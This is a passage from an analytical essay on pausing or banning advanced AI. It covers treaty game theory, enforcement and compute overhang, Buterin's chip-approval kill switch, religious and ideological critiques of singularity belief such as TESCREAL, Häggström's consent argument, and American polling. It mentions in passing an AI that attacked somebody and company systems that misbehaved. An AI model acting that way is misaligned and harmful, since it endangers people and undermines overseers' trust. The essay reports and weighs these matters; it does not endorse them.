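Amodei hopes to influence competitors even when they don't agree to stop. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Zvi thinks, the better practices don't make up for the faster race.

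Governments could make a longer pause possible by stopping everyone at once, but each would suspect the others of cheating. How much this matters depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that two countries can each race or pause. A country gets 10 points for winning and −10 for losing. It gets 0 if both pause, and also 0 on average if both race with equal chances. Any race has a probability *p* of causing a disaster worth −100 to both. If the other country pauses, racing is worth

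10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is more than 0 only if *p* is below about 9 per cent. At lower risks, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. At higher risks, each would rather pause as long as it can trust the other to pause too. Inspectors could provide that trust.

An agreement to slow AI is much easier to keep if both governments fear the danger. If one thinks the risk is 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 1 per cent, the second has a reason to cheat. Evidence about the danger, such as an honest report on an AI that attacked somebody, may help a treaty as much as better inspection.

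Whether countries would agree to a slowdown also depends on the terms. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while seeking its cooperation, and says a slowdown need not end America's lead. China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place, unless its leaders fear AI more than they fear being second. The AI Futures Project's proposal would offer China more by spreading power across countries and companies, but American politicians may like it less for that reason.

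### Would enforcement concentrate power?

One danger Bostrom lists is that enforcing a pause would require a powerful system of control and push the world toward totalitarianism. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed law. Freedom Bunker quotes his objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

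Inspection alone doesn't lead to tyranny. International inspectors have visited chemical plants around the world since the 1990s, and this hasn't created a world government. Counting chips in a large data centre is much less intrusive than watching what people do at home. A race to build AI could also concentrate power, because the first company or country to control a superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else.

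The objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, which is roughly the recent rate. After five years, it would take about 400 chips. A treaty that began by inspecting a few dozen enormous buildings would then have to cover thousands of ordinary ones.

To slow AI development, Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms. That is consistent, but inspectors would have to police what scientists study and publish. Joy accepted in 2000 that verification would require people to give up some privacy and freedom of action. Pause advocates who want a ban to last for decades should be equally frank about this.

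### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Bostrom's list also includes an "overhang". If companies stop training larger models but continue to buy chips and discover better algorithms, they can make a huge leap when the pause ends. Society would also have missed the chance to get used to the models in between.

If the computing power available for training kept growing about fourfold a year during a three-year pause, the first model trained afterwards could use about 64 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level through three yearly fourfold increases. A six-week delay would allow an increase of only about 17 per cent.

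This probably exaggerates the jump. Much of the growth comes from spending, and investors would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, though they would still buy some because people would keep using existing models. Governments could also make developers resume in stages, perhaps doubling the computing power every few months and testing each model before training the next. This would reduce the danger from surplus chips, but it wouldn't help much if a researcher had found a far better algorithm during the pause. Banning such research would help, but it would require the intrusive policing just described.

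### Would a pause ever end?

Bostrom also fears that people would keep extending a temporary pause until it was permanent. He compares them to a swimmer who sincerely plans to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. If officials are usually neither very old nor very sick, they personally lose little by waiting, and by the time they grow old, younger officials will be making the decision.

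The Statement on Superintelligence is open to this objection, because scientists may never reach a consensus about a machine nobody has built. Its supporters can reply that people shouldn't build a machine while scientists remain divided over whether it will kill everyone. A pause with a fixed end date has the opposite fault, since it would end even if researchers had learned nothing.

Scientists have ended a moratorium before. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers complied, met at Asilomar in California the following February, and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. However, they were far fewer than today's AI developers, and they weren't giving up billions of dollars in revenue. With that much money at stake, an AI pause seems more likely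 to end too early than to last for ever, at least while companies or individual governments control it. Bostrom's fear of a permanent pause is more plausible if a single international body with no competitors is in control.

Pausing too early could also make people less willing to accept a pause later. A failed campaign for a pause might have the same effect if no catastrophe followed. Events since 2023 only partly fit this pattern. The companies ignored the first letter and no catastrophe followed, but two of them slowed down three years later when their own systems misbehaved. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign might still do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

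His fourteen dangers can't all apply to the same pause. It can't be both so weak that everyone continues in secret and so strict that nobody can ever resume. But making a pause stricter to prevent cheating also makes it harder to end and gives more power to whoever enforces it, which is a good reason to look for a narrower measure.

### Speeding up the defences

Bostrom advises hurrying protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, which he calls "differential technological development". This adds to Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment. For example, governments could fund vaccines and rapid diagnostic tests while discouraging research that makes viruses deadlier. If terrorists were going to be able to engineer a pandemic in 2035 and doctors were going to be able to stop one in 2038, bringing the defence forward by two years and delaying the threat by one would close the gap without anyone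 giving up biology.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to favour inventions that help people protect themselves without giving anybody power over them. One of his examples is cleaning indoor air with better filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light. If each person with a virus infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If clean air halves transmission, it leads to about 58. Cleaner air helps whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and nobody needs to identify the virus in advance.

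Air filters are an unusually easy case because they are hard to use as weapons, and software is more difficult. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems during its security work. Anthropic can use the list to make repairs, but a thief who got it before the repairs were made could use it to break in. An AI that finds such faults helps whichever side acts on them sooner, so a government that wanted to favour defence would have to control who got the tool and make sure those users could repair systems quickly.

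Research on AI safety has the same problem. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, partly to make AI do what people want. The method also helped turn an awkward text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off much of the present race. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, so someone at the company has to decide what counts as safety, and the company benefits commercially from a broad definition.

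Joy would probably object that the best defensive technologies are themselves dangerous. This objection is weak against air filters but much stronger against using powerful AI to defend against other AI.

Buterin seems to accept that defences like clean air might not be enough against a superintelligence. In January 2025 he described how governments might cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, if liability law proved too weak. In one version, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could use it to stop its rivals while keeping its own machines running. This scheme resembles Merkle's central server, and it would answer part of the objection about concentrated power. But manufacturers would have to build the control into their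 chips years before anyone needed it, and it would not affect chips they had already sold.

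## Is belief in the singularity a religion or a political ideology?

Most people who argue about pausing AI assume that superintelligence is a real prospect. Some critics are more interested in why people believe this, and explain belief in the singularity as a religion without God or as an ideology that suits the very rich. Either explanation could be right about the believers even if superintelligence does arrive.

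### The shape of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies in New York, calls the movement "Apocalyptic AI". He compared the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, including 4 Ezra and Revelation, and concluded that the modern books borrow their structure from the old ones. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his argument. The parallels are roughly these:

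| | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The righteous suffer under the wicked | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| A new world | God creates a New Jerusalem | Intelligent machines spread through the universe |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that can't decay | People upload their minds into machines |
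| Two stages | Christ reigns for a thousand years before the earth ends | Technology makes a paradise on earth, then replaces biological life |

Belief in the singularity does resemble religion, and Kurzweil sometimes encourages the comparison. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." But similar stories can arise independently, since anyone who hopes to escape death soon will probably describe a new kind of body and a great change that is coming.

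Some historical evidence links belief in the singularity to Christianity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) mentions a possible connection between singularity believers and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was drawing human minds together towards Christ. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. This connects an early transhumanist with a Christian vision of the end of history, but it doesn't show where Moravec got his ideas.

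The comparison also fits some believers much better than others. Ancient apocalypses promise that good will triumph, and the young Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to bring much the same. He now expects it to kill everyone and is trying to prevent that. This makes him more like Jonah, who warned the people of Nineveh that their city would fall, and God spared it after they changed their ways.

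### Lanier's half a manifesto

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped pioneer virtual reality, objected to the beliefs of his own friends and colleagues. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called their creed "cybernetic totalism" and listed six parts of it:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
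4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed.
6. Computers will soon take command of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier thought the last belief shared a doctrine of historical predestination with some of history's worst ideologies. His more original complaint was practical. Alan Turing had suggested that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in conversation, but Lanier pointed out that it could also pass because people had lowered their own standards. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they didn't need because crude credit-rating software rewarded them for it. In doing so, he wrote, we "make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart". People who expect machines to become intelligent may be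 especially willing to put up with bad software.

This is still a useful warning, but Lanier went further and called AI a belief system rather than a technology. He wrote that people had shown no sign that they could write software that would design its own successors. That was fair in 2000, but it's hard to defend now that METR has measured AI speeding up AI development. However, the upheaval his colleagues expected by 2020 didn't happen either.

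In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil agreed that subjective experience is important. So a person can expect a singularity without accepting the whole creed, and Lanier asked readers to judge his doubts about the sixth belief separately. Lanier also admitted that his refusal to give computers moral standing ultimately rested on faith. Functionalists can't prove their view of the mind either, so people who believe in the singularity are not the only ones with unproved convictions.

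Lanier later added an economic argument. Translation programs learn from translations that people wrote, but the money goes to whoever runs the computers. Lanier compared this to telling labourers that they are building pyramids for a god when they are building them for an elite. If everyone thinks of the program as an independent mind, they can easily forget the translators. This point about who gets paid is a good one even if nobody's attitude to AI is religious.

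### What would the resemblance show?

If Geraci is right that the singularity offers people what religion has offered them, they have a reason to believe in it regardless of the evidence, and their confidence should count for less. Their belief could still be true. Better evidence is how fast models improve and whether research gets harder, which people can measure whatever they hope will happen.

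A more telling sign of faith would be a refusal to accept failed predictions. The record is mixed. Yudkowsky missed several of his predicted dates, but he also gave up the belief on which his early plans depended. Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for decades, perhaps out of stubbornness or perhaps only because neither has arrived.

The resemblance to religion has more to do with how believers behave. Max More has warned against "passive singularitarians", who wait for the singularity as some Christians wait for the rapture. Someone who is certain that a machine will cure ageing by 2045 has little reason to support research on ageing now, or to ask what would happen if the machine were dangerous. More complains that such people leave the future to others. Someone with no religious feeling could make the same mistake by trusting a graph of technological progress.

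### Thiel and the Antichrist

Religion can also supply an argument for building technology faster. In the autumn of 2025 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early funder of both OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he expects the Antichrist to win power by promising safety from disasters such as nuclear war and dangerous AI, and then to rule through a world government. He said that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people of that type.

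Without the theology, Thiel's worry is that fear of extinction could lead people to accept a worldwide tyranny. Bostrom and More explain the same worry without the Bible. Revelation also offers no practical guidance on how to count AI chips.

The theology makes compromise harder, because a government can negotiate with people it thinks want too many inspections but would struggle to negotiate with people it identifies with the Antichrist. It also doesn't reliably lead to Thiel's conclusion, since Leo XIV reads the same scriptures and praises human limits.

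### TESCREAL

In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published the best-known political criticism of these beliefs, by Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR after leaving Google. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope people will merge with technology and spread through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of a community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. Longtermists think people should give great weight to the far future when making decisions.

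Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think many people trying to build AGI still share that movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people, and so produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

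The argument for narrower AI systems is strong and doesn't depend on the history of the Extropians. An engineer can test a program that reads chest X-rays by running it on thousands whose correct diagnosis doctors already know, but she can't draw up a complete list of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Companies would answer that one general model already does many narrow jobs well, and that they can test it on each job before selling it for that purpose. But customers will also use it for purposes nobody tested.

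### How strong is the link to eugenics?

Some of the evidence is undisputed. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres points out that Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also found a 1990s email from Bostrom to the Extropians' list that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised and repudiated the email in 2023, but he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres thought this fell well short of withdrawing the claim.

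Torres also quotes a 2002 paper on existential risk in which Bostrom considered whether humanity might become less intelligent if clever people had fewer children. The passage is genuine, but Bostrom went on to note that IQ scores had been rising and that natural selection was probably too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. The quotation alone makes him seem much more worried than he was.

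The connection to Huxley is also less direct than it looks, since More says he coined "transhumanism" independently. Whether today's transhumanism is eugenics depends on what "eugenics" means. Transhumanists generally reject coercion such as forced sterilisation. Philosophers use "liberal eugenics" for letting parents choose their children's genes, and Torres applies the term to transhumanism as a whole, but a seventy-year-old who takes a drug against ageing isn't selecting anybody's genes. The history is a good reason to watch for contempt towards people with low test scores, though it doesn't show that everyone who wants to be more intelligent feels it.

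In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tried to measure the effects of this history. She and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics.

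Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The classifier put each paper in one category and counted research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost never be classified as safety. Silva acknowledges that the definitions are the study's main design decision. The near-absence of race is still notable, because safety researchers could ask, for instance, whether a filter for dangerous requests wrongly blocks people who write in African American English.

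But the figures don't support the eugenics explanation very well. Outside the three ethics conferences, about 114 of 67,600 papers focused on race, or 0.17 per cent. Most of the 67,600 had nothing to do with AI safety, so technical researchers evidently neglect race whether or not their field has transhumanist roots.

### Money and shared membership

Torres's account of who knew and funded whom is better supported. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", had been an Extropian. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Thiel helped start OpenAI, and Musk called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". In *The Curious Sci Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked why these ideas deserved attention, and Torres answered that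 people linked to them held power. Musk had been running a government cost-cutting office, and Vice President JD Vance regarded Thiel as a mentor.

This shows that people who believed in AGI, or in transhumanism more broadly, helped start the leading companies, but not how much those beliefs matter now. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers ideology just as important. The ideology has been weaker in China, yet DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, also says it is trying to build AGI. Its founder may have picked up the goal from Americans, but there is little sign that he needed Extropians or effective altruists to make it attractive. Competition and money would probably keep the race going even if every transhumanist lost interest.

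The same network also pays for attempts to stop the race. Tallinn's institute organised both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Torres replies that accelerationists and people who fear AI share a vision of a technological utopia and disagree only about how to reach it. That is true of Yudkowsky and many accelerationists. But their disagreement includes whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, so a label that covers both sides can't help anyone choose between them.

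### Does the bundle hold together?

Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies. By that definition, a transhumanist extropian and a rationalist effective altruist would both qualify, even if they had none of the ideologies in common. They might still share friends and funders, but nobody could infer from the label what either of them believed. Brennan raises the same problem in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asking whether the label is informative. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently in league with them.

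Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, notes that many people linked to these ideologies don't hold all of their views, and that many AI researchers don't know how close they are to the ideologies. The paper's argument is therefore about the ideas that drive the field rather than what each person in it believes. This makes the argument fairer but harder to test, because finding a researcher who has never thought about posthumans doesn't count against it.

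David Wood offers himself as a counterexample in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*. He is a transhumanist and expects a singularity, but he rejects longtermism and says he cares about catastrophes because they would kill people now alive. He opposes accelerationism and successionism too. He compares the TESCREAL label to blaming every atheist for Stalin's murders. The comparison is too harsh, since Torres's main examples did know and fund one another, but Wood is right that accepting one of these ideologies doesn't commit a person to the rest.

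The movement's politics also vary. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two British scientists who imagined redesigned human beings in the 1920s, both became Marxists. James Hughes, a sociologist who once directed the World Transhumanist Association, combines transhumanism with social democracy, and he and Eli Sennesh have called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory. These examples count against treating transhumanism as a right-wing project, but they are weaker evidence against the charge about eugenics, because many British socialists in Haldane's day also supported eugenics.

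Torres is least convincing when explaining people's motives. According to Torres, Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war to stop AGI because he puts trillions of future people ahead of those alive now. But suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure that a data centre will produce a machine that kills all eight billion people. The expected death toll from leaving it alone would be 7.2 billion. If bombing it would remove that danger but carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed four billion, the expected death toll would be 200 million. Someone who cared only about living people would reach the same conclusion from the same beliefs. Torres does have evidence that the far future mattered to Yudkowsky, who once said that if enough people survived there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". But Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger was enough to justify the risk without that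 concern, so a critic needs to challenge the estimate.

Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023) describes a broader fear that believers in a glorious future could use it to justify extreme measures. People have done terrible things for the sake of utopias, so this fear is reasonable about anyone who treats a prediction as certain. It applies both to those who would risk human extinction to reach the stars and to those who would start a war to prevent extinction.

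### Becker's billionaires

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer trained as an astrophysicist, argues that Silicon Valley's visions of the future appeal to billionaires because they turn every problem into a technical one, justify endless growth, and promise escape from death and other limits. He draws on physics as well as interviews. Mars, for instance, has poisonous soil, almost no air and far more radiation than the Earth's surface. Becker argues that even an Earth struck by a large asteroid would be a better place to live, which badly damages Musk's case for Mars as a refuge.

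It has much less bearing on superintelligence, which doesn't need air. Becker's explanation of motive is also incomplete. Self-interest may better explain why billionaires took up and spread these ideas than why anyone thought of them. Investors in AI gain if governments believe that AI will save the world. But the Extropians were discussing uploads in the early 1990s, when few of them could hope to profit, and Yudkowsky's proposed ban would wipe out the value of the leading AI companies.

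### Whose catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, make a more limited criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total amount of well-being. They present this as an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single thinker has to match.

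Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes lost potential. By that definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. They think most people would find this bizarre. One low estimate allows for 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, while Bostrom's highest figure is 10⁵⁸ simulated lives spread through space. The peaceful society would contain only one life for every 10⁴² possible ones, so anyone who simply adds up lives would see almost no difference between that society and extinction.

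Cremer and Kemp also cite one survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members in which 90 per cent of the 760 who replied were men. They object to a small group with wealthy backers choosing on its own which risks everyone else will run, though they say that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong. They want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from how bad it would be, and to let many more people help judge the resulting policies.

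This is probably the fairest of the political criticisms, because readers can check it against published definitions without guessing anyone's motives. But the approach has become less uniform. Bostrom's own 2026 calculation leaves out future generations.

### Making AI seem inevitable

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, ask why so many people expect AI to transform society, leaving aside whether AI will be good or bad. They find the same pattern in very different writers. The American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling, extended the trend to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that a singularity would come than about what would cause it. Altman has described the coming technological future as "unstoppable".

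Fisher and Severini think the same assumption can go unnoticed in more careful work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organisers, and people who think AGI is nonsense are less likely to answer questions about it. If 20 per cent of experts expected AGI soon and were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 43 per cent of the answers. However, the bias may not have changed the result much. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2047, close to the dates Bostrom had reported.

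The sceptics have relied on curves too. The physicist Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, argues that growth always levels off. In 2005 he fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in America and expected it to stop at about 72 per cent of the population. It has since reached about 92 per cent. Growth in that share has to stop somewhere, but he couldn't predict where from the curve.

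Unlike other forecasts, the belief that the singularity is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks its rivals will certainly build AGI sees no safety benefit in holding back, and a government that thinks the same won't bother to propose a treaty. Each then gives the others more reason to hurry. People can act this way in good faith. Vinge dreaded the singularity and had nothing to sell, but he still argued that bans were useless.

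Human cloning suggests that people can sometimes choose not to pursue a technology even when they know how. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many commentators assumed that a human baby would soon follow. Governments banned human cloning, most scientists refused to try it, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. AI is much harder to restrain because, unlike a cloned baby, it offers large profits and military power.

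## Who should decide, and what do people say they want?

If people can reject a technology, as they have so far rejected human cloning, someone has to decide for everyone. At present, a few AI companies mostly decide whether to build more capable systems. Olle Häggström thinks these companies have no right to do so without the public's consent. Libertarian transhumanists would leave the decision to individuals and markets, while technoprogressives would give it to democratic governments. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI pauses and bans many times since 2025, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

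### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, although the driver asks his passengers first and Altman does not ask the people he might put at risk. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also endanger eight billion people, and nobody knows the probability.

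Nothing is free of risk, so people must accept some level of it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't name his, but he thinks the present risk is well into double digits and far too high. He also warns against applying the limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

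Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He doesn't mean consent in the medical sense, which would let each person refuse, and he concedes that technological progress would stop if everyone on Earth had a veto. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asked for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

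A majority's consent is different from the consent in the taxi. If two of the three passengers wanted to jump, the driver should still stop for the third. If 60 per cent of the world's people agreed to build superintelligence, more than three billion would not have agreed. Democracies impose some risks on people who voted against them, such as those from nuclear power stations, but not a substantial risk of killing everyone. So majority support seems necessary, but it may not be enough while the risk is high.

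### Does refusing a cure need consent too?

Waiting would also lead to the deaths of people who haven't agreed to it, including some who would gladly have gambled on superintelligence. If a majority votes to wait, an eighty-year-old with heart failure may die because of a decision she opposed.

One reply relies on the difference between killing people and failing to save them. A dying man may take a dangerous experimental drug, but he may not put it in the town's water supply, even if that is the only way he can get it. This distinction makes a ban harder to defend, because a government that stops a company from making a cure does more than fail to help. Someone who holds back a lifeguard is partly responsible for the drowning, but holding him back would be right if his rescue had a fair chance of drowning everyone else on the beach.

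Another reply is that voters who refuse this year can agree next year, whereas nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. This is a good reason to require more agreement for launching than for waiting. But waiting doesn't help the people who die in the meantime, and the argument gets weaker if the refusals continue for decades.

Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people put others at risk every day without asking, by driving to work or passing on the flu. The argument therefore has to be about how large the risk is. Häggström accepts this for tiny risks, and says he wouldn't object to a traffic manoeuvre with one chance in 10³⁰ of killing him. But driving also differs from building superintelligence in that most people benefit from one another's driving, insurers compensate many of the victims, and voters can change the speed limit.

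### Markets or voters?

Max More would let adults choose their own enhancements and would have courts make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. But the next AI model could also endanger people who have never paid for a chatbot and haven't agreed to the risk.

Libertarians have a particular reason to worry about risks imposed on other people, because if people own their bodies, as More's case for morphological freedom suggests, nobody else may gamble with them. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought people could ban a very risky activity if they compensated those the ban disadvantaged. On that view, supporters of a ban on superintelligence might owe the old and the sick compensation, such as much more money for ordinary research on ageing.

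James Hughes developed the main technoprogressive answer. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that people should control their own bodies, but that democratic governments should regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. He had earlier answered Bill Joy's call for relinquishment by recommending international regulation instead. The Technoprogressive Declaration, which he and other transhumanists issued in 2014, also called for international cooperation against existential risks.

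Sharing the benefits matters to consent as well as to fairness. In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets about 1,400 more years. If only one person in ten got the treatment and the rest had their usual 40 more years, someone who didn't know which group she would be in could expect 176 years on average. The highest risk she should accept for launching now rather than never would then fall from 97 to about 77 per cent. Someone who knew she would be left out would have no reason to accept any risk.

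A promise of equal access might therefore win people over, but a government could keep that promise only if it still controlled the machine. Elected governments also answer only to their own citizens, and Congress represents about 4 per cent of the people an American company's superintelligence could kill. International regulation, which Hughes prefers, would help to represent the rest, though More would worry about how much power the regulators had.

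### What did the pollsters ask?

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The firm first described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Thirty per cent then said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 per cent said that developers should wait until it had been shown to be safe and controllable. Only 16 per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

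The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that just 5 per cent of respondents chose "as quickly as possible". Its president, Max Tegmark, then claimed in a press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95 per cent includes about 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business, as well as everyone who was undecided.

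Other pollsters have asked about similar policies in different words. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports responses to a question about a pause, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) to one about a prohibition. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between policies. Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, reposted figures from the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank. Those figures are less certain because they are second-hand.

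| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Searchlight, around January 2026 | US voters | Regulate AI, or ban further research? | 62% regulate, 18% ban |
| | | Ban AI, or leave its development unregulated? | 30% ban, 34% unregulated |
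| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| | | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
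| | | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

### Pause, ban or regulate?

About two-thirds of Americans support a pause or a ban when it is the only proposal pollsters offer, but most prefer regulation to a ban when both are available. The clearest example is an AI Policy Institute question about local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, 57 per cent chose to ban data centres, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safety rules and help for workers. Many people apparently chose the ban only because they disliked the alternative more.

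Support also depends on what "ban" means. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, and people easily preferred it to no regulation. Searchlight's ban seems to have covered AI research in general, and it narrowly lost. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably support the first ban and oppose the second.

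The AI Policy Institute also asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 82 per cent agreed. If Yudkowsky is right that no company can do this with present methods, they were agreeing to a ban. Yet 66 per cent had preferred standards to a ban. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48 per cent gave both answers, probably because they think of proving control as a safety standard. Campaigners for regulation and for a ban can both claim these voters' support. The voters would have to choose between them only when a company said it had met the standard and others disagreed.

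The AI Policy Institute wants regulation, and its release for an earlier poll, *New Polling*, includes a call for "AI legislation now". The Future of Life Institute's February survey asked about prohibiting superintelligence after six questions that set the institute's own principles against opposing views, which may have made people more likely to agree. Even so, 24 per cent weren't sure about the prohibition, compared with 14 per cent who weren't sure whether people should have a way to shut down powerful AI.

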